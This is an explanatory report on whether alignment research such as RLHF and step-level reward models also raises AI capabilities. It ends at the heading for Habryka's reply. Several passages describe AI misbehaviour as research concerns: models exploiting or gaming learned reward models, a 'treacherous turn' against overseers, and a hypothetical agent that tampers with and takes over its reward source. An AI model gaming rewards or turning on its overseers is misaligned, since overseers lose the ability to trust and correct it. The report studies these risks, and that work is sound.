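# Can alignment research avoid making AI systems more commercially useful?

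## What the argument claims

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend. The field grew out of a fear that a very capable system pursuing the wrong goals could do enormous harm. Much of the research now uses the language models behind commercial products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and a good deal of it makes those products better. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this work speeds up the development of the systems it is supposed to make safe, and about what they should do if it does.

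One product launch shows how alignment and commercial usefulness can overlap. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of a language model released on 16 April 2026, lists better instruction following first among the highlights of early testing. Earlier models interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts of them, while the new one takes them literally. A researcher who fears AI systems that disregard people would welcome this change, and so would a customer tired of an assistant that skips parts of a request. Users also told the company that they could hand over difficult coding work that used to need close supervision. The improvements went beyond following instructions, since Axios, in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), reported a company chart in which the model beat its predecessor and rivals from OpenAI and Google on a number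 of benchmarks.

Some people conclude from cases like this that the overlap is close to total. ThomasW (2023), in *ThomasW's Quick takes*, describes two camps. One accuses AI companies of pretending to do alignment research while they work on making models more capable. The other holds that the two kinds of work are so closely tied that nobody can do good alignment research without producing capability gains. Spelled out, the second camp's reasoning, together with what it implies for anyone who wants to avoid such gains, goes like this:

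1. Alignment research aims at models that follow instructions, tell the truth and stay under human control.
2. Customers pay for models with those properties, so progress in alignment raises revenue.
3. Revenue draws investment, and it draws competitors.
4. Investment pays for computing power and researchers, which raise the capability of later models.
5. Empirical alignment research, meaning research that trains or tests real models, succeeds only by producing models that are more obedient, honest or controllable.
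6. So a rule against alignment research that advances capabilities at all would forbid nearly all empirical alignment research.

People who accept all six steps can still reach opposite conclusions. Those committed to the rule will conclude that researchers should stop most empirical work and perhaps turn to theory, while those who think the empirical work is indispensable will reject the rule.

### The terms

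In this report, alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers and users intend. *Alignment and capabilities* (2023), a question posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where alignment researchers debate, shows why the definition needs the word "tries". Programmers intend a chess program to win at chess, so if alignment meant doing what they intend, a program that won more often would be both more aligned and more capable, and the two properties would seem to be the same. Under the definition used here, a weak chess program that tries to win but loses is perfectly aligned, even though it is bad at chess.

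Capability is what a model can do when people draw its abilities out well, whether or not it does so by default. Usefulness is what a model does for its users in ordinary use, and it can rise while capability stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), another launch announcement, contains an example. A user tells the older model, GPT-5, always to respond with six words, and GPT-5 agrees in six words. When the user then asks where to travel in the summer, it suggests Japan in six words but adds four more sentences. GPT-5.1 Instant, given the same instruction, answers both this question and the next one in six words. GPT-5 was able to write a six-word answer, since it had just done so, but GPT-5.1 Instant kept to six words without the user having to repeat the instruction.

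The example covers only that exchange, not the whole release, because OpenAI also claimed better results for GPT-5.1 on mathematics and coding tests. In *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively described the release as "Same intelligence, better mundane utility?" A smaller case from the same week is clearer. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, celebrating that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if users asked it to in their custom instructions, though the model could already write sentences without them.

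Following instructions is also not quite the same as being aligned, because people do not always mean what they write. Anthropic warned that prompts written for earlier models could produce unexpected results with Opus 4.7, and its guide *Working with Claude Opus 4.7* advises users to re-read their standing instructions, since the model may now apply a phrase like "be brief" more strictly. If a user never meant the phrase strictly, the model has become more obedient but possibly less aligned. Anthropic also reported different gains in the two areas, calling the new model substantially better at following instructions but only a modest improvement in its automated tests for misaligned behavior.

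Spillover, which some writers call a capabilities externality, is the effect of safety or alignment research on the general progress of AI. It comes in two forms:

- **Direct spillover** happens when the technique itself raises what models can do. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of debate, a method that Irving and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a judge. In the same paper, debate also improved the accuracy of image classification.
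- **Indirect spillover** happens when a more useful model brings in revenue, investment and competitors, which then raise capability. The six-word answer is no evidence of direct spillover. But if better manners keep subscribers paying, OpenAI has more money for its next model.

Under the strict spillover rule in step 6, researchers should not do alignment research if it advances capabilities at all. The rule's supporters worry about timelines, meaning how long it will be until AI systems are powerful enough to be dangerous. Shorter timelines leave less time to work out how to align such systems.

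### Three readings of "necessarily"

The claim that alignment research necessarily advances capabilities can mean three different things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

One answer to the question in *Alignment and capabilities* makes the overlap true by definition. If "capabilities" covers anything that makes an AI system more useful or desirable to a person or company, then alignment research is a subset of capabilities research, because people want systems that do what they intend. The answer adds that this subset is very small. Faster and cheaper chips, better programming tools, better training algorithms and the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) all make AI more desirable, but none of them is progress in alignment. Charlie Steiner's *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* comes close to the same position, stating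 that "alignment is a type of capability" because a brilliant system that ignores its user's wishes is useless.

A definition of this kind makes the conclusion true but no longer a concern for people who want to limit spillover. They fear that dangerous abilities will arrive too early, and calling an honest model a capability gain does not bring those abilities closer. The forum answer also gives a reason to doubt that customers pay for everything desirable. In its example, future AI learns somewhat as brains do, guided by built-in drives like hunger and pain, and somebody would have to discover which drives lead to honesty and kindness. According to the answer, a company could sell the system without that discovery, just as high-functioning sociopaths can plan and do science without compassion, and the product would stay profitable as long as people could control it. The person who asked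 the question doubted that companies neglect the problem, since the leading ones seemed to be working hard on honest and cooperative models. That objection is fair for chatbots but weaker for systems that could hide their goals, because customers cannot pay extra for a property that nobody can check.

On one reading, the argument is true because a method that makes a model more aligned also, by the way it works, makes it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. Raters reward correct answers as well as polite ones. Steiner distinguishes two kinds of dual use. RLHF has inherent dual use, because other people want it for the same purpose alignment researchers built it for, which is getting complicated human preferences into a machine. Other research has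 instrumental dual use. For example, a researcher may study robustness to unusual inputs as one part of a larger alignment plan, and someone with no interest in the rest of the plan may use the result to make models work in new domains. Steiner worries less about alignment research that makes existing products five percent better than about work that helps make entirely new abilities possible.

How widely this holds is an empirical question, and most claims about it rest on impressions. *Alignment and capabilities* lists RLHF, most or all robustness techniques and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to write out its reasoning) as alignment methods that also raise scores on standard tests, but describes the judgment about RLHF as a loose impression. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide meant mainly for people who work on capabilities, lists a dozen or so areas that serve both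 alignment and capabilities, from factual accuracy to interpreting what happens inside a network. Because the guide was written to collect overlaps, its list doesn't show how much alignment research falls outside them.

On this reading, the argument describes a market tendency. An alignment technique can make a model easier to sell without raising its capability, and the profit then encourages developers to build more capable models. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* lists as one attraction of alignment work that it can make product launches possible. Steiner warns that if alignment research makes it more profitable to build bigger models, or systems that plan and act outside the laboratory, dangerous AI may become feasible before anyone understands how to build safe AI.

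The tendency varies in strength and has exceptions. It also depends on replaceability, the extent to which others would soon have done the same work anyway. *Alignment will happen by default* argues, with some hesitation, that models are turning out well-intentioned as developers train them harder. If that is right, companies get much of the sellable kind of alignment through their ordinary work, and an individual researcher adds little to their revenue. Steiner thinks researchers should not be much reassured by how many others work in their field. He counts about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022, so one good paper is about a fiftieth of that year's work in the subfield. Alignment researchers also choose the sort of robustness that matters for very powerful systems, which few others study, and he guesses that their influence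 is diluted in a crowd of effectively about ten.

The six steps depend on the market reading, because only steps 2 to 4, which are about customers and investors, connect an obedient model to a more capable successor. The tendency must also hold for nearly every individual empirical project, and the rule must count even faint indirect spillover. If the rule's supporters care only about direct spillover, the market steps are irrelevant, and someone has to show, for each technique, that the method itself raises capability. The definitional reading supports neither version. "Alignment research shortens timelines" is a claim about cause and effect and doesn't follow from "alignment is a kind of capability", though it is easy to slide from one to the other.

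Step 5 has its own weakness, because empirical research includes tests, and a test can succeed without improving any model. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *Defining alignment research*, an essay on how to distinguish the two kinds of research, would like to see a study of how a powerful system trained with RLHF would behave if it had credible opportunities to take over and plenty of time to think. Such a study could succeed by finding something alarming, without immediately improving any product. The developer might later use the finding to build a better product, but that spillover would be slower and less certain than step 5 implies.

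### What counts as alignment research

The "nearly all" in the conclusion depends on what counts as alignment research, and researchers disagree about that. Ngo argues that alignment and capability are properties of AI systems, and that problems arise when people use the same terms to classify research.

Ngo gives three reasons. First, nobody can predict well what a piece of research will lead to. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and ended up with laws that govern everything on Earth. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about the danger from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and among its most pessimistic members, regards most existing alignment research as useless or harmful, while Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF early, has defended that research. Third, most machine learning research improves performance in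 some narrow area and should count as neither alignment nor capabilities research. Ngo calls it applications research, and there is so much of it that he distrusts the usual comparisons between the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers.

His replacement sorts research by its character. One scale runs from work on a model's average performance to work on its worst behavior, which may be rare and may appear only when the model expects to escape detection. The other runs from engineering, which tries to make things work, through the scientific study of behavior to the study of the cognition behind the behavior. He places some typical fields as follows:

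| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (training larger models) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause failure) |
| **Science of behavior** | Optimization science (how training works) | Scalable oversight (helping people supervise work they cannot check unaided) | AI control (staying safe even if the model is working against its users) |
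| **Science of cognition** | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a network) | Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering a network's parts) | Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) |

Ngo reserves "alignment research" for work near the bottom right corner and "capabilities research" for work near the top left, with a spectrum between them. He admits that the exact placements are subjective. RLHF sits right next to scaling, so under this scheme it is not a central case of alignment research. Anyone who adopts the scheme can therefore accept that RLHF sped up AI development but deny that this shows much about alignment research.

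The scheme does not rule out spillover, and Ngo does not claim that it does. Tools for reading a network's internals can also help people get more capable behavior from it, and methods for supervising models can help produce better training data. Even in agent foundations, which sits in the far corner and is about as theoretical as the field gets, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept work secret because it was concerned about advancing capabilities. Research in the bottom right corner does have a weaker commercial pull. Ngo notes that in practice there is heavy pressure to sacrifice worst-case performance for average-case performance, and customers see the average case every day.

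The commenter who proposed the takeover study prefers a simpler test, which would count research as alignment research if the researcher's main goal is to make AI systems aligned. He argues that people usually state their motives and can judge them more easily than the distant effects of their work. Ngo replies that the test would admit a project to train a new frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, as long as its designers wanted it for alignment experiments. He suspects that some of the people who build such models at Anthropic think of their work this way. He also fears that grants would go to people who profess the right beliefs. The commenter answers that he would judge a grant proposal by how useful the work looks, and that he meant his definition as advice to researchers about what to aim for.

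Other definitions shift the boundary between alignment and capabilities even more. One reply to *Alignment and capabilities* uses "alignment" in what its author calls the original, strict sense, for methods that keep working after AI systems have become much more capable than people and institutions. In that sense, the author writes, the distinction from capabilities is "not fuzzy at all". This definition excludes much of what companies call alignment, including RLHF if, as the same reply recalls Yudkowsky saying, it stops working at high levels of capability. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* takes a broader view and proposes, as safety work, to measure and improve how well language models reason about questions with no available ground truth, such as those of philosophy. The strict spillover rule would forbid this because it is deliberate work on a capability.

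So the share of alignment research that the rule forbids depends heavily on who decides what counts as alignment research. If alignment is about what a system is trying to do, RLHF counts wherever it falls in Ngo's table, and so does most of the work that companies do to make models follow instructions. The six steps have the most force under this definition because it includes the most commercially attractive research. Experiments can partly settle how much of that research raised capability directly and how much only made models easier to sell, and RLHF is the technique with the longest record.

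## Training on human feedback: preferences and reasoning steps

A language model that has had only its first round of training is a poor assistant. It has learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large collection of text, and the most likely continuation of a request is often not an answer. Researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns), for a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more requests for stories, as though it were continuing a list of writing exercises.

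The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues. The paper introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with RLHF. Researchers had previously used RLHF on simulated robots, Atari games and text summaries, and OpenAI applied it to nearly everything its customers asked for. InstructGPT wrote the frog story, but the paper also reports that GPT-3 could manage similar tasks with more careful prompting. It is unclear whether the training gave the model a new ability or only drew out one it already had.

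### How the method works

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained the model in four steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some that the contractors had made up. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses from different versions of the model.
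3. The researchers trained a separate language model, the reward model, to predict these rankings. It takes in a prompt and a response and produces a single number.
4. The main model then responded to about 31,000 customer prompts for which nobody had written or ranked anything. The reward model scored each response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the main model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

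To fit the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues minimized this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y_w* is the response the contractor preferred, *y_l* is the other response, and *r* is the score given by the reward model, which has parameters θ. *K* is the number of responses a contractor ranked, so the fraction in front averages over all the pairs in a ranking. *D* is the dataset of comparisons. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ of the difference in scores is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer *y_w* to *y_l*. If the two scores are equal, the estimate is 50% and the loss for that pair is 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower,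 the loss rises to 2.13. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment, and a model that pursues its scores without limit may end up with strange responses that people would dislike. In the last step, the researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

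The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under π_SFT, the model trained only to imitate demonstrations. The constant β sets the size of the penalty. A response that π_SFT would almost never produce receives a large penalty, so training tends to shift probability among responses that were already possible.

That design suggests, but does not prove, that RLHF mostly draws out existing ability. Capability includes whatever good prompting can draw out, so the fair comparison for InstructGPT is GPT-3 with the best prompt anyone can find. Researchers often approximate this with few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples before the request. If GPT-3 then matches InstructGPT, the training drew out an ability that was already there, but a remaining gap would not settle the question, because a better prompt might close it.

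### InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and tested them on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT's responses to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The small model was still much less capable than the full GPT-3. On translation from French, with examples in the prompt, it scored 27.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while GPT-3 scored 39.9. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short passage, the small model was right 56% of the time and GPT-3 79%. The contractors were rating usefulness, and they preferred the small model, probably because it did what the prompt asked.

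When the models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time if GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Two researchers spent an hour each looking for good prompts, and the team used the one that led to the highest reward model score. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further.

Part of what InstructGPT learned from its training was what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The researchers explained that the public collections had less varied prompts and concentrated on tasks that are easy to grade, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of customers' use. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made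 up about 57%. The market reading of the argument would predict this success on customers' own prompts, and a company could achieve it without making the model any better at reasoning.

The truthfulness results are harder to classify. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions, many about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. In automatic grading of the largest models, 25% of GPT-3's answers were both true and informative, compared with 69% of InstructGPT's. Telling GPT-3 to say "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain raised its share of true answers from 28% to 57%. But the share that were both true and informative fell slightly, to 23%, so GPT-3 was mostly avoiding mistakes by declining to answer. None of the three prompts tested brought GPT-3 close to InstructGPT.

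This is the paper's best evidence that training did something prompting could not, but it doesn't show that InstructGPT had learned new facts. A model trained to predict internet text will repeat common myths because they are common, and it may have seen the correct answers too. Another test avoids this problem by using customers' tasks in which the prompt contains everything the model needs, such as summarizing a document. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these cases and GPT-3 in 41%. The model only had to stick to the text it was given, so training seems to have drawn out an ability that GPT-3 already had but used unreliably.

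RLHF made the model worse on several standard tests. A loss of performance, money or time from making a system aligned is called an alignment tax. To reduce it, the researchers mixed the reinforcement learning with some of the original training, in which the model predicts ordinary text. The table shows the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included examples. Higher is better, but the scales differ between tests.

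| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF mixed with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading that requires counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mixture recovered most of the losses but doubled the training time for this stage. Scores on DROP and translation stayed below the original model's, as did SQuAD scores when the prompt contained no examples. Contractors liked the mixed model about as much as the one trained by RLHF alone. If RLHF had raised general ability, scores on these tests should have risen, but the only gains were a modest one on HellaSwag and some on smaller tests.

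This training used less than 2% as much computing power as the original GPT-3 and produced a model that customers much preferred. The imitation step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day) and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment for their customers' tasks than training bigger ones. That conclusion could alarm anyone who worries about indirect spillover, because it points companies to an inexpensive way to raise revenue. It could also have persuaded a company to put off building a larger model. How much investment followed ChatGPT's release later that year, and how much of it was due to RLHF, is a separate dispute.

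### Anthropic's models of different sizes

A month after the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic reported a much more favorable result for general ability. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, without the demonstrations that OpenAI had used. Workers talked with a model that offered two responses at each turn. When the goal was helpfulness, they picked the better response. When the goal was harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the worse response, which the researchers treated as the one to avoid.

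Bai and colleagues tested the models on knowledge, common sense and reading before and after RLHF. Small models did worse after the training. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better, at least when the prompt contained no examples, and the researchers put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. They concluded that their alignment training had enhanced the capabilities of large models.

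Whether that conclusion holds depends on the definition of capability. With examples in the prompt, the large models did about equally well before and after RLHF, because the examples showed the original models what kind of answer the test required. By the definition used here, RLHF made the models more useful rather than more capable. The gain was still real, because few customers write several worked examples before asking a question.

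A coding experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers applied their usual RLHF in ordinary language, with hardly any code in the human feedback, to models that already had extra training on Python code. The largest model then solved more problems on HumanEval, which tests short programs by running them. But the improvement was modest, and the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when given a couple of code examples in its prompt. RLHF also didn't help when the prompt contained faulty code, although a model trying to do what its user wants would ideally write correct code anyway.

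The dividing line at 10 billion parameters may not be exact. Nearly all the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so smaller models learned from judgments about text unlike their own, which may have lowered their performance. Still, Bai and colleagues argued that somebody who had tested RLHF only on small models would have concluded that alignment reduces performance. They suggested that reaching the right conclusion may have required models near the state of the art. If so, spillover is harder to avoid than it first appears, because researchers who want reliable alignment results have a reason to build, or at least obtain, the most capable models.

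The researchers also asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or makes the model concentrate on some of its existing behaviors, though they warned that the question might be ill-defined. During much of the training, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from where it started. Small changes to the model would produce this pattern, because if training changes the model by a small amount δ, the reward rises roughly with δ and the divergence with δ². They noted that the pattern resembles rejection sampling, in which researchers generate many responses from the unchanged model and keep the best. They proposed that training counts as focusing existing behavior while this relationship holds, and that new skills would appear, if at all, beyond that range. Most of their RLHF seemed to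 stay within it. They presented the idea as a conjecture, and it would be risky to rely on it heavily.

Others have argued from these results that alignment and ability go together. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay from the alignment community, cites Anthropic's paper and points out that even companies with little interest in alignment adopted RLHF because it made their models competitive. One commenter objected that the essay credits RLHF with an effect of the instructions given to raters. If raters were told to reward only helpfulness and ignore harmlessness, the commenter expected ability to stay the same or improve. Anthropic's data fit the objection, since workers who judged only helpfulness preferred models trained only for helpfulness. Training for harmlessness makes models less useful in some ways, as refusals show. But this report counts helpfulness, in the sense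 of doing what the user intends, as part of alignment. The objection therefore separates a part of alignment that makes models more commercially useful from a part that makes them less so, but it doesn't show that helpfulness falls outside alignment.

### Rewarding each step

RLHF usually scores a whole response at once. For a long piece of reasoning, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, an alternative is to score every step. Researchers developed this method for safety as well as practical reasons. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), another OpenAI paper, notes that models trained only on final answers regularly reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In the worst case, a system trained to earn a reward might learn to exploit it. Scoring the steps rewards the model for reasoning that people have approved and makes the reasoning easier for them to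 read.

Researchers call the two approaches outcome supervision and process supervision. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines them compactly. An outcome reward model takes a question *q* and a full solution *x* and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the question, the steps so far and the next step *x_t*, and estimates the probability that this step is correct:

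$$p = \text{ORM}(q, x) \qquad\qquad p_t = \text{PRM}\big([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t\big)$$

Lightman and colleagues used the process version to choose among solutions. They started with GPT-4 before any RLHF and trained it further on about 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained one copy to write solutions in separate steps and kept that copy fixed. Contractors labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of its solutions as positive, negative or neutral. To get more from each label, the researchers mostly showed contractors solutions that had a wrong final answer but that the current reward model had rated highly. In a smaller experiment, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

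For each test problem, the fixed model wrote up to 1,860 solutions. The process reward model scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so a solution with ten steps at 95% each would score about 60%. The highest-scoring solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. An outcome reward model did slightly better than taking the most common answer, and the process reward model did much better than both. On 234 questions from recent examinations, mostly in science and mathematics, the process reward model chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

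The comparison between the two reward models was not quite fair, because they had learned from different solutions. The researchers repeated it with smaller models trained on identical data, using their large process reward model instead of humans to label the solutions. Scoring steps again gave better results with every amount of data they tried. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in accuracy between the two methods on grade school mathematics. Lightman and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller amount of step-level feedback in that study.

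The labels didn't change the model that wrote the solutions, so every correct solution the system submitted was one that the model could already produce. In this sense the method drew out existing ability. But the system also had to pick out the correct solutions, and training the reward model to do that took hundreds of thousands of human judgments. On one hand-picked trigonometry problem, only 0.1% of the model's attempts succeeded, about two in 1,860, and the reward model found one of them. The labels therefore let the system solve a problem that the model alone almost always got wrong.

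This makes the distinction between drawing out ability and adding it less clear. If capability includes whatever people can draw out of a model, then a better way of drawing it out shows that existing models are more capable than anyone had measured. Likewise, a dangerous ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts may be harmless until somebody builds a judge good enough to pick out that attempt. So the finding that a technique "only" draws out ability is less reassuring than it sounds, particularly for people worried about timelines.

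Lightman and colleagues describe their result as a negative alignment tax, because the method they consider safer also performed better, and they hope this will lead more developers to adopt it. Their experiments measured performance by counting correct answers, but their case for safety rests on argument. They did not test whether a model trained this way would be less likely to exploit its reward. They also said it was unknown how far the result would extend beyond mathematics.

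### What later work kept

Preference training has become simpler since 2022. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for training helpful models but used AI feedback for harmlessness. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper about adapting models to new languages, lists several methods that don't need a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, applies the comparison formula above directly to the language model. Another needs only a judgment of whether a single response is desirable. These methods still train models on what people want from a response, which is the part of InstructGPT that customers noticed.

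Scoring each step spread through research on mathematical reasoning, where people value it mostly for accuracy and have worked mainly on replacing the expensive human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) traces this history. A method called Math-Shepherd judges a step by having a model continue from it many times and checking how often the continuations reach the right answer. Later work scaled this up with tree search, and *LeanPRM* takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro to train a much smaller model to judge reasoning steps. That judge is part of a benchmark for testing models' reasoning, which is closer to the original safety purpose.

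The performance advantage also has limits. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites research in which existing process reward models typically failed on problems harder than those in MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade school problems, and did worse than models that write out a critique of each solution. This weakens the hope that step-by-step scoring would improve performance enough to justify the extra work everywhere.

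Many developers now train reasoning models with rewards from a program that checks whether the final answer is right. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, removes the learned reward model, which was a known weak point. Bai and colleagues had split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a language model against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, that reward model was giving higher scores than the other, a sign that the language model was exploiting its errors. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), process reward models improve on outcome reward models but bring this weakness back, because they too are learned and a model can game them. The paper proposes using programs to check individual steps as well.

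A program that checks only a model's final answer is hard to fool with a wrong answer, but it can still reward bad reasoning that reaches the right one, which Lightman and colleagues wanted to avoid. Some developers may reward both final answers and reasoning steps. *The case for a negative alignment tax* calls the release of OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment, and mentions a fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to misuse. But it is impossible to tell from a finished model's scores which part of its training produced them, so o1 is weak evidence for step-by-step rewards in particular.

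Whether training adds ability is also a more pressing question for reasoning models than it was for InstructGPT. Lightman and colleagues deliberately left out the next step of training the model that writes the solutions on the reward model's scores. That training could turn a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts into the model's usual answer, and repeated rounds might lead to solutions the original model would never have found. Their setup suggests that a developer could distinguish these cases by sampling the model thousands of times before the training and checking whether any attempt solves the problems that the trained model solves later.

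## The dispute over how far RLHF sped AI up

Experiments on a model cannot measure indirect spillover. The most detailed public argument about its size began in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, with Paul Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led a team there before he left at the start of 2021 to concentrate on theory. His post defended that work against people in the safety community who thought it had done more harm than good. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments, and the two exchanged estimates of how many weeks ChatGPT had taken off AI timelines.

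### Christiano's defense

Since 2015, Christiano had thought that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it to act in ways they judge highly. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a system might behave well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers (a "treacherous turn"). But before 2017, most researchers he talked to had a more mundane objection, that human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He worked on RLHF partly to get past that objection.

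Christiano's main claim is that researchers need basic solutions before they can work productively on harder problems. It is hard to interest people in a failure that RLHF would not fix if nobody has built RLHF or observed the failure. Building the system also tests predictions about it, and Christiano thinks the safety community trusts weak arguments about how RLHF will eventually fail too much. Other proposals also build on the same methods. Debate and recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate work they could not judge alone, both require a model to learn from an expensive overseer. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. Christiano also says that researchers learn to put theory into practice only by doing it. He fears that if the alignment community avoids every problem whose solution would make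 AI useful, it will have no engineering experience when it needs some.

Work on the methods meant to build on RLHF went more slowly than Christiano had planned. In the comments, he says the most compelling argument against his impact is that most of these methods did not work well with GPT-3 and seem to have started working only with later models. He had expected debate to give interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could therefore have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at a smaller scale. This weakens the case for having built RLHF so early, but does not refute his claim about basic solutions.

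Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet important to companies' revenue, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more in time, but thought companies would have adopted it by then anyway. He also expected safety research in general to speed AI up only a little, because safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and each additional person contributes less when many are already working on the same thing. One commenter replied that capability progress is easier to make than alignment progress. Christiano answered that this makes no difference, because the speed-up depends on how much safety researchers add compared with everyone else, and easier progress raises both amounts.

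He later added a footnote estimating his own contribution. His wild guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who had sped AI up most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent and perhaps shortened timelines by a few days. These two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

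Christiano wants RLHF research that is presented as alignment work to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, not just a vague association between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment. He favors projects on failures too rare to show up in training, questions whose answers people cannot easily check, and cases where a model seems to know something that it does not tell its users. He grants that if training on human evaluations cannot work, that would be a powerful argument against his work on RLHF, because most of the benefits would not be real. He thinks the arguments for that conclusion mostly apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. A pessimist like Yudkowsky could accept all of Christiano's estimates of how much RLHF sped AI up and still think it did more harm than good.

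Christiano also wants researchers to create small examples of the failures they fear. One commenter worried that even this would advance capabilities, and gave the example of an experimenter who trains an agent, sees it tamper with the source of its reward, and adds a penalty for coming close to tampering. A colleague suggests rewarding exploration as well. The agent then avoids the reward source for a long time while it learns about its surroundings, and finally takes over the source in a single attempt. The two researchers have demonstrated an alarming failure, but they have also shown that rewarding exploration makes an agent more competent. Christiano replied that the main way to produce such behavior is to put a weak system in a situation where it has the same motive that a strong one might have later. Researchers could do this by pairing a weak model with an even weaker overseer, without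 discovering anything new about how to make models capable.

### Habryka's reply

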